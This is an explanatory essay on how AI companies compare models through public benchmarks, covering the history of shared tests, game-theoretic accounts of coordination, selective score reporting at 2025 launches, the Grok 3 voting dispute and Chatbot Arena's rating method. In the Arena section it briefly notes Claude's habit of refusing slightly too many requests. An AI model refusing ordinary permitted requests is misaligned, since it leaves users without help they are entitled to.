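# Why AI companies compare their models by public benchmarks, and whether shared institutions could do better

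## How AI came to be compared by shared tests, and what a coordination failure is

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The tester puts every question to the model, checks its replies against an answer key and reports the share it got right. An often-cited definition from Raji and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers adopt the data and metric as its shared way of comparing methods.

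Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and usually announce a new one with a list of benchmark scores. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observes that chief executives recite their company's score on the MMLU benchmark to shareholders. Many people in the field distrust these scores because the company that profits from a high score often picks and runs the tests. Yet no common comparison that people trust more has replaced them, partly because of how the practice developed and partly because of what each company stands to gain or lose by agreeing to a shared test.

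### From a neutral scorer to the launch announcement

Around 1960, several American groups were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, transferred the resulting 1,800 characters to punch cards, and tried other people's methods on them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, reports that one method that had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests scored only 19.6% on the shared data. Differences in the handwriting could produce such a gap without any cheating, so a score on one set of samples was not a reliable guide to performance on another. Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that a real standard should be more complete than his.

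Shared tests became an institution in the 1980s through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions, and the poor results contributed to a decade of distrust. When DARPA resumed this funding in 1986, the program manager Charles Wayne tied it to measurement. Every group worked on the same closely defined task with the same data, and a separate government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the test sets and scored the results. Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework. Raji and colleagues also credit Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had been promoting the idea for speech recognition and whose company supplied data.

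*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes a version of the framework with an agreed training set, an agreed metric, a secret test set and a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by score. Impartial outsiders build the data and run the evaluation. The test is called "held-out" because the organizers keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a system on them. Separating training data from test data soon became routine. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) records that TIMIT, a speech collection released on CD-ROM in December 1988, came already divided into the two parts.

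Few of the people involved liked the new regime at first. Some government agencies doubted that measuring a weak technology would improve it, and Orr and Kang quote a complaint from the research side that it felt like "being in first grade again." Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think that no other sort of program could have won American funding at the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the framework's success to DARPA, which had both the authority and the money to make it the norm. But money cannot fully explain that success, because some laboratories joined the evaluations without a DARPA grant.

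Later benchmarks spread without a sponsor of that kind. ImageNet became the usual test for recognizing objects in photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, became the usual test for understanding English sentences. Orr and Kang describe how a dataset typically gets this status. A team tests its model on a dataset, perhaps only because it is available. If the model does well and other people cite it, anyone who later claims an improvement has to report results on the same data. Researchers now mostly scored their own systems, often on test sets that anyone could download, but academic custom still limited which tests they chose. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

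GLUE also quickly became saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them. Its makers followed it with a harder version, SuperGLUE, and models passed the human score on that one within eighteen months.

After commercial chatbots arrived, companies began to publish new scores mainly in their own announcements instead of peer-reviewed papers. Orr and Kang use Google's Gemini models as their example. In the paper introducing the models, Google reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result to date on 30, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google chose the benchmarks, and no outside reviewer had to approve the paper before it was public. Google also acknowledged possible contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which is hard to rule out when a company trains on text from across the web.

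### Why outsiders need a signal

A customer cannot tell how good an AI model is by inspecting it, and may not be able to tell by using it either. A law firm that has a model summarize contracts might learn only years later, in a dispute, that one summary left out a clause. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models. According to the paper, customers use benchmark scores as stand-ins for abilities they cannot assess, funders base investments partly on them, and regulators and journalists watch them too. This makes a score a public signal, meaning information that outsiders can see and use to judge a model.

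*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial market to test how much an imperfect signal helps. Participants worked through three kinds of task, one of which was spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to an AI system from a pool that contained some bad ones ("lemons", after the American word for a bad used car). Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well the system would generalize. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only accuracy, and one group saw both.

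People who saw no information about the systems used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little from round to round. Showing accuracy alone improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it helped less when most systems were lemons. Participants who saw both scores had full information but still did not choose ideally, passing only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

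So even one incomplete number can help a buyer a good deal. In the experiment, however, the number was true and came with every system, whereas real sellers choose what to show. Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers often disclose much less than economic theory predicts, and they cite the highlighting of favorable benchmarks as an example in AI. In theory, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, nearly all sellers end up revealing everything, because staying silent makes a seller look bad. But with hundreds of benchmarks available, a buyer cannot infer much from the absence of any one.

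A second weakness lies in the signal itself. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias from such things as contamination, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. As *B* falls, the noise grows. And *B* does fall, because a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. If every model gets a question right, or every model gets it wrong, it ranks nobody. A fixed test therefore loses information as models improve, even if everyone behaves honestly, and the hard new questions it needs come from experts who are scarce and expensive.

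Esposito and Zhang then ask who will pay those experts. Suppose that a benchmark's maker captures only a fraction *α* of a valid test's value to society. The maker will stop investing once *α* times the benefit of further work equals its cost, which is sooner than would be best for society. This result is derived from the assumption that *α* is below one, which seems safe for a public score because anyone can read it without paying.

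### The claim that nothing better exists

One explanation for why benchmarks survive is that they are the least bad public signal available. Branford and Kraft (2026), though severe critics of benchmarking, offer a version of this explanation in *The Benchmark Trap*. They observe that growing awareness of the flaws has not made companies promote their scores any less. They attribute this partly to the place benchmarks hold in the culture of AI development and partly to the fact that "so far, there is a lack of a better alternative."

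The case for comparing models by public benchmarks rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. User votes measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct. A customer's private trial can be far more relevant to that customer, but nobody else sees the result. Independent testers can publish their results, but their budgets are tiny beside those of the companies they test. Journalists can quote a score on a named public test, and rivals can try to beat it. Changing a test's design does not guarantee an improvement. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market in which language models played the companies, funders and regulator, then switched its benchmarks from public to secret. The gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on most of the benchmarks but widened on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it cannot support stronger conclusions.

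"Nothing better exists" can mean that nothing better is possible, or that nobody has had sufficient reason to build it. Branford and Kraft lean toward the second reading, since they call the resulting injustices avoidable. Esposito and Zhang's fraction *α* provides one mechanism by which people could lack sufficient reason to build something better.

Hardt defends benchmarks on other grounds. He holds that they worked, though he grants nearly all of the critics' points, including that benchmarks invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. His evidence is that models tend to rank in the same order across datasets, even though a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs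 on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. On this evidence, readers can learn something from a flawed test if they ignore the exact scores and look only at which model is ahead.

The defense is weaker for today's models, as Hardt explains. ImageNet-era models all trained on the same data, whereas companies now train on different, undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher just because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Another problem is that, in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order at the top. I would add that a ranking requires every model to be run on the same test, which could be taken for granted with ImageNet. If two companies report results on different tests, those results don't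 give even a rough ranking.

### Two games

Whether rival companies can adopt a common test by themselves depends on their incentives, which game theory can describe. A coordination failure is an outcome that no party can leave by acting alone, even though everyone would be better off with another outcome they could reach together. For example, two companies, X and Y, are each about to launch a model, and each can report its results on a common test or on its own selection of tests. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to X (first) and to Y (second).

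| Game 1 | Y uses the common test | Y uses its own selection |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses the common test** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **X uses its own selection** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this example, a company that chooses what to report gets a payoff of 2, whatever its rival does. If both companies use the common test, each gets 3, perhaps because buyers trust a comparison more when they can check it. If only one company uses it, that company gets 0, because it shows its weaknesses while its rival shows only strengths.

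X does best by doing what it expects Y to do, since using the common test gets X 3 rather than 2 if Y uses it too, but 0 rather than 2 if Y doesn't. Both outcomes are stable, so two companies can stay at 2, 2 for years although each would prefer 3, 3. This is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, stresses that the obstacle is trust. With the numbers above, X should choose the common test only if it thinks Y is more than two-thirds likely to do so. More players make this harder. If the test is worthless unless all six companies use it, and each decides independently, a company needs to be about 92% sure of each of the other five.

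A convener can solve this game by naming a test and a date and letting each company see that the others have committed. The agreement then holds without enforcement, because a company that leaves lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. The laboratories that joined DARPA's evaluations without a grant may have been in roughly this position, with participation worth the effort once the others had joined.

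| Game 2 | Y uses the common test | Y uses its own selection |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses the common test** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X uses its own selection** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose a company gains by leaving the common test while its rival stays. It might advertise the three tests on which it leads and take customers from a competitor whose weak results are public. If Y stays, X gets 4 by leaving and 3 by staying. If Y leaves, X gets 1 by leaving and 0 by staying. X does better by leaving in both cases, and the same is true for Y, so both leave and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A convener doesn't help here, because X would leave even if it were certain that Y would keep a promise to stay.

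A penalty for departing from the common test changes the result. If it is greater than 1, the common test becomes the better choice in both columns. If the organizers catch only half of all departures, the penalty has to exceed 2. DARPA could withhold a grant, and a consortium of the kind that database and chip makers formed can refuse to publish a result that breaks its rules. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, made the same distinction for agreements between states. According to Stein, some agreements, such as extradition treaties, need only assurance about what the other states want. Where each party gains by cheating, the parties need machinery to monitor one another and secure compliance. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Here, that error would mean creating a body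 to enforce use of the common test when an invitation to use it would be enough.

AI companies launch models again and again, and repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose, adapting an example from Skyrms, that there is a 60% chance of another round after each launch, and that Y will use the common test until X departs from it, then never again. Over the expected run of launches, X earns 7.5 by staying with the test and 5.5 by departing, so it does better to stay. But against a rival that always departs, X earns 1.5 by starting out on the common test and 2.5 by departing from the beginning. X's best choice therefore depends again on whether it trusts Y to use the test. Y's threat to abandon the test also works only if Y can see that X departed. A careful reader can notice a missing benchmark, but may not be able to tell that a company trained on the test questions,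 or ran a test many times and reported only the best result.

Which table fits the AI industry depends heavily on how buyers and journalists respond to scores. If they discounted scores that a company had picked for itself, a company would gain little by departing, and the first table would be closer to the truth. The second table is closer if they reward the most impressive headline.

Both tables count only what the companies gain, and neither covers the possibility that the companies like things as they are. If each company valued using its own selection above 3, even when its rival did the same, there would be no coordination failure between them, but customers and governments would still lack a comparison. A convener would then have nothing to offer the companies, and pressure for a common test would have to come from customers or the law.

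## What AI companies chose to report at their 2025 launches

A company launching a model picks the tests, usually runs them at its own expense, and decides which results to publish. Rival companies could still settle on the same tests, as researchers once settled on ImageNet. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted how often companies did so in 2025.

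### Which tests the companies shared

The three researchers followed eleven developers that ranked high on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes, and had an entry among the notable models in Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Seven are Western (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The developers made 139 releases during the year and included at least one benchmark score in the announcements of 112. The researchers went through the announcements by hand and, according to the notes on their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, counted a benchmark only if the company named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. They left out research papers and model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many models, because they wanted to know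 what companies advertise to the general public.

The researchers found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common was AIME 2025, the questions from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination for high-school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analyzed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. (These percentages fit a total of 94 releases, so the researchers seem to have merged or dropped some of the 139.) If two of those 94 releases are picked at random, there is about a 22% chance that both report AIME 2025 and about a 6% chance that both report the tenth most common benchmark.

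The next most popular benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, came seventh. Even the most popular benchmarks rank differently across the industry. GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranks first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed ones. A buyer choosing between a closed American model and an open Chinese one probably has the fewest shared benchmark results to compare.

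The headline percentages understate how many tests direct rivals have in common, though the published figures don't show by how much. The dataset includes models that generate images or process speech, and nobody would expect a math score for a speech translator. Also, 28.1% of the tests came out during 2025, and developers had little time to adopt those published in the autumn. To select the important benchmarks of 2026 for an audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) still had to filter for shared ones. It took the tables from five release reports and kept every test that at least two of them cited, on the assumption that two developers would not independently choose a test that didn't matter.

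Companies also present the same test as measuring different abilities. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have offered it as evidence of reasoning. xAI first put it under "coding" and later under "cost-efficient intelligence", while Alibaba has used vague headings such as "post-training" and "text". Some of these may be table headings chosen without much thought, but a customer who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may be comparing programming problems with science questions.

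Companies also increasingly write the tests themselves. For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer that helped create the test reported its own model's score on it, and about half of those 36 date from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company can have a good reason to write a test, since a model with a new ability may need a new one, but its rivals have little reason to adopt a test designed around a competitor's product.

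Published criticism of a test seems to have little effect on its use. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was released in late January 2025. In July, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The months after this report were roughly half of the time the test was out that year, but they had more than 60% of its mentions in launch announcements, so companies were using it at least as often as before.

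None of the 231 benchmarks measures bias or safety, partly because the count leaves out model cards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists a bias test called BBQ among those OpenAI used for GPT-5, which launched in August 2025. So OpenAI measured bias but apparently did not think the result belonged in the announcement.

### Hidden results and innocent omissions

The dataset records only the results that companies published, so a missing score may mean that the company hid a bad result, never ran the test, or dropped it as saturated. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mostly as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The counts fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if each marketing team had simply picked the benchmarks that seemed relevant to its product.

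*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to testing for intent, and its result favors the companies. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability. The researchers made separate estimates from two groups of recent benchmarks: nine on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score, and ten on which none had. If developers train for the tests they report, or report only the flattering ones, models should look stronger on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps just as large (average p-value 0.22), so the difference may be chance.

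A null result from nineteen tests does not rule out a modest effect. A larger problem is that the method pools all the companies. If OpenAI reports tests that suit its models and Google reports tests that suit Google's, both sets go into the "reported" group, where their advantages offset each other. The finding is therefore decent evidence against the idea that reported tests inflate every model's apparent ability, but weak evidence on whether each company picks the comparisons it wins, which are the ones that matter to a buyer choosing between two models.

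### Why two scores on the same test may not be comparable

Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have run it differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what developers disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It names four choices in the test setup that can change a result: the prompt, the software around the model, how testers sample its answers, and how much computing power it may use while answering. Developers differed considerably in how much of the setup they described, and many gave only basic information.

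The prompt matters because a tester can ask the model a question on its own or show it several solved examples first. A scoring program may also mark a correct answer wrong if the prompt did not make the expected format clear. Tools can change what a question tests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so for some problems a model that can run code may try all thousand possible answers.

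A model's score can depend heavily on how it is run. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% with several copies working on each question, according to Scientific American. The regular version cost $30 a month and the multi-agent version $300. All three scores are true, but a customer on the cheaper plan would not get the performance behind the highest one.

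The number of attempts is easier to analyze. Under "pass@1", the model answers once and that answer counts. Under "cons@64", short for consensus, it answers 64 times and the most frequent answer counts. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts, so its expected pass@1 score on that question is 60%. With 64 attempts and a vote, it will be right about 95% of the time if all its wrong answers agree, and more often if they vary. But if its most likely answer is wrong, voting makes it fail more often. Because the gain depends on the model and the question, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Voting also takes about 64 times as much computation.

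Two models given one attempt each may still use different amounts of computing power. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they tend to do better when allowed to write more. One attempt at a high reasoning setting can use far more computing power than one at a low setting, and a table headed "pass@1" would not show the difference.

### The dispute over Grok 3

These choices led to a public argument in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the launch post, reported that the model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 using "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The exam was only a week old, so contamination was unlikely. xAI's charts compared its models with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures behind the comparison.

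| AIME 2025 score | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 3** | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| **Grok 3 mini** | 82 | 90.8 |
| **o3-mini (high effort)** | 86.6 | no figure given |

An OpenAI employee objected on the social network X that xAI had compared scores its own models got by voting across multiple attempts with a single-attempt score for o3-mini. With one attempt each, the order reverses, and o3-mini leads Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points and the full Grok 3 by 9.3. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had only done what OpenAI did in its own charts.

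OpenAI had published voted scores too. Data Phoenix argues that the two cases differ because OpenAI gave the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it even with a single attempt. xAI gave the advantage to the model it was promoting. The argument seems right on this narrow point, and the difference makes xAI's chart the more misleading of the two.

But xAI's case was stronger than it looks from the AIME 2025 scores alone. It labeled the voted score and also published the single-attempt ones. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Since OpenAI's model led on the 2025 exam and xAI's on the 2024 exam, either company could have drawn a fair, single-attempt chart with its own model on top. Also, the o3-mini score came from MathArena, which Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's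 math capabilities* treats as an independent evaluator, while xAI tested its own model.

Other people complained about what xAI left out. *Go Grok Yourself*, a commentary from the week of the launch, notes that xAI published no model card and only a handful of benchmarks, "which of course means they are selected". It also quotes a user who noticed that the chart in xAI's livestream omitted o3, OpenAI's stronger model. OpenAI had not yet released the full o3, so xAI could reasonably leave it out of a comparison of available products.

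Babuschkin's defense was, in effect, that OpenAI had departed from plain scoring first. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way. The dispute also shows that departing had a downside. Outsiders spotted the mismatch within days because xAI had printed the label and the exam was public. They could not have spotted one in a test that xAI ran and never mentioned.

### Why silence does not force companies to reveal everything

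In theory, buyers punish that kind of silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this forces even weak sellers to disclose, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose that many companies have taken the same test and that their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers who see no score from a company assume that it is average among the silent ones. If no company publishes, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

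In practice, sellers often oppose having to disclose information about their quality. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association opposed a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If customers already assumed the worst about any restaurant that didn't display a grade, the association would have had little reason to object.

AI launches most clearly fail the condition that buyers must know the seller has the information. Missing scores were normal at the 2025 launches, so buyers could not tell whether a company had withheld a score or never run the test. In the example above, if half the companies never took the test, buyers cannot tell which ones, and the untested models are as good on average as the rest, unraveling stops at a score of about 41. Companies that scored below 41 stay silent, and buyers value every silent company at about 41. A company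 that scored 10 is therefore valued about 31 points higher than if it had disclosed its score.

The theory also requires truthful disclosures, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the result therefore depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers honest. Such laws may deter a company from inventing a score, but xAI's 93.3% was true. To compare models, buyers need scores from a known setup, and no general rule requires companies to use one. Outsiders can rerun a public test, and *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' creators did. These corrections come after the launch, when the headline score has already influenced buyers.

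Disclosure must bring the seller little or no expense or competitive harm. Publishing a number is almost free, but running a long test with tools and many attempts is not, and rivals can use a weak result in their own advertising. For the richest companies, the expense of testing is probably a smaller obstacle than the risk of helping rivals.

Sellers must also know what their audience wants, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a model in which they don't. A company with an extreme result may please one kind of investor and put off another, so publishing is a gamble. If it stays silent, both kinds pay a price near the average, which a cautious company prefers. An AI company might face the same choice over whether to publish how often its model refuses risky requests. A hospital may want frequent refusals, while a security firm that tests software for weaknesses may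 want very few, so publishing the rate would win one customer and lose the other.

### Choosing five tests out of twenty

Selective disclosure can create an apparent lead even when nobody cheats and no company has a bad result to hide. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and their makers run both on the same twenty tests. On each test, the difference between their scores is pure noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. That is modest, since the two AIME exams in a given year have thirty questions in total, making each question worth 3.3 points.

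X's company now publishes the five tests on which X does best relative to Y. In twenty draws from a normal distribution, the five largest lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.21 overall. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that gives X an average lead of about 2.4 points. Y's company can publish the five tests on which Y does best relative to X and also show a lead of 2.4. Both announcements would be accurate and use the same setup throughout, but they would have no test in common.

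A reader who knows some statistics could be more misled than one who knows none, because they might treat the five tests as a random sample. The standard error of the average would then be 0.9 points, and a lead of 2.4 points would look far too large to be chance. The lead also grows with the number of tests to choose from, reaching about 4 points for the best five out of a hundred. A company can increase it further by testing several private variants of a model and publishing only the best one.

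Real differences between leading models can be smaller than this. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and that the tiny gaps between them on the headline benchmarks did not settle which model to use. In xAI's own table for Grok 3 with reasoning turned off, Grok 3 comes first on seven of the eight tests, but it leads Gemini 2.0 by only 0.8 points on one of them and 0.5 on another. To its credit, xAI also reported the eighth test, which Gemini wins.

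Buyers who understood this could subtract 2.4 points from every advertised lead. They would no longer be fooled on average, but they still would not learn the other fifteen results. They would also discount an honest company's lead. If X's company had picked its five tests before running any of them, buyers would still attribute a real lead of 2 points to selection and mark it down to below zero. The company would then have little reason to be honest again. It could avoid the discount only by choosing its tests before it saw the scores, in a way outsiders could check.

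## Chatbot Arena: how crowd votes became an industry ranking

University researchers opened the website Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It is a preference arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Visitors write the questions, so a company cannot publish only its best five tests out of twenty. The site later changed its name to LMArena and, in 2026, to Arena.

### From a prompt to a rating

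A visitor types any request, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that discards conversations mentioning a model or its maker, since a voter who knows which model is which may vote for the brand.

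The site then has to turn these votes into one ranking, although many pairs of models rarely or never meet. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives every model a single number for its strength. On the scale that chess players use for their Elo ratings, a model that leads another by *d* points wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so *P* is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 20-point lead gives about 53% and a 200-point lead about 76%. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so buyers cannot judge from a rating whether a model's answers are good enough to use.

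A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the method puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. That prediction can fail if C is good at the things A is bad at.

The site first ranked models with the method chess federations use, in which the loser of each game gives points to the winner and recent games count most. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, explains why the group switched to a method that ignores the order of votes. Most models stay the same after release, so the order should not matter, and the group had the full record of votes to calculate from.

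Small leads take many votes to establish. If two models are truly 20 points apart, the stronger one should win about 52.9% of their direct matchups. The 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 0.98/√*n* after *n* votes, so it takes roughly 1,160 votes to shrink to 2.9 percentage points, the leader's margin above one half. Even with that many votes, random variation would obscure the lead about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 2,400 votes. A 10-point lead needs four times as many votes as a 20-point lead.

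The site spreads a model's votes over many opponents. Under the rules LMArena published in May 2025, a new model joined the leaderboard after about 3,000 votes, or sooner if its position was already clear. If its opponents are about equally strong and their ratings well established, 3,000 votes leave a margin of error of about 12 points on the new model's rating, and about 18 points on the gap between two such newcomers. To account for this uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues ranked one model below another only when their margins of error did not overlap, so several models could share first place.

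### Why the ranking caught on

When the site opened, a program could mark a multiple-choice test but could not judge a poem or a travel plan. In the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) said they wanted a method that could handle such open-ended requests, place a new model after relatively few trials and rank all models in a single order. They collected 4,700 votes in the first week and ranked nine models. Vicuna, which LMSYS had built itself, came first. Because the votes were blind and the researchers released the voting data so that others could repeat the calculation, there was less reason to suspect the result than if a company had announced it.

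Fresh questions also made contamination less of a problem. Chatbot Arena had no answer key for a company to train its model on, and visitors kept writing new prompts.

The site also avoided the stag hunt's problem of trust, because it needed no agreement among the companies. Its staff could add any publicly available model, and they said they chose the ones they thought the community wanted to see. A company could not keep a released model off Arena by saying nothing, the way it could leave an embarrassing benchmark out of its launch announcement. Companies soon had reasons to cooperate as well, and by early 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral were working with the site to include their latest models.

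No AI laboratory ran the site, but companies with an interest in the results helped pay for it. Chiang and colleagues thank Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others, for their support.

Journalists came to treat the ranking as a measure of which AI companies were ahead. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommends it to anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down in the AI model world". According to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, the ranking influences funding and the timing of launches and publicity.

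People also bet on the ranking through Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for wagers on future events. Both offer contracts on which company or model will be "best" on a given date, which DeFi Rate explains means first on Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* lists about $7.5 million traded on Polymarket and $291,000 on Kalshi for August 2025. OpenAI's chances on Polymarket reached 73% in mid-August, before Google retook the lead and won.

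The rules of these contracts can affect who wins more than the quality of the models does. Struct reproduces the rules of one contract for October 31, 2025, which picked the company with the highest score regardless of the margin of error. An exact tie was to be settled alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI. Bettors need a number that is published on a known date and that neither side controls, and Arena supplies one. The betting is better evidence that Arena's scores are convenient for this purpose than that bettors believe the top-ranked model is the best.

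### What the votes measure

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. They had Berkeley graduate students compare the answers without seeing the models' names and check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of cases, so much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

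Such mistakes make models look closer than they are. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 81% of the time, and the two experts did so 87% and 89% of the time. On the rating scale, the users' votes give GPT-4-Turbo a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' votes give it a lead of 330 to 370. Users and experts ranked the models in the same order because one was far better. The check is weak evidence that users would correctly rank two leading models that write equally well but differ in how often they are wrong.

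Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested raters with deliberately flawed answers and found that they preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This became a pressing issue on Arena in mid-2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above models that most specialists thought stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and Claude's habit of refusing slightly too many requests.

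LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and formatting. For each battle, the researchers measured how much longer one answer was than the other, as a share of their combined length, and made similar comparisons for headings, bold text and lists. They then added these differences to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimated the effect of each alongside the models' ratings. The adjusted ratings should reflect the content of a model's answers rather than their length or formatting.

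Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. If the researchers scaled length in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time. That is worth about 43 rating points, more than twice the 20-point lead in the earlier example. After the correction, a version of GPT-4o stayed first, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

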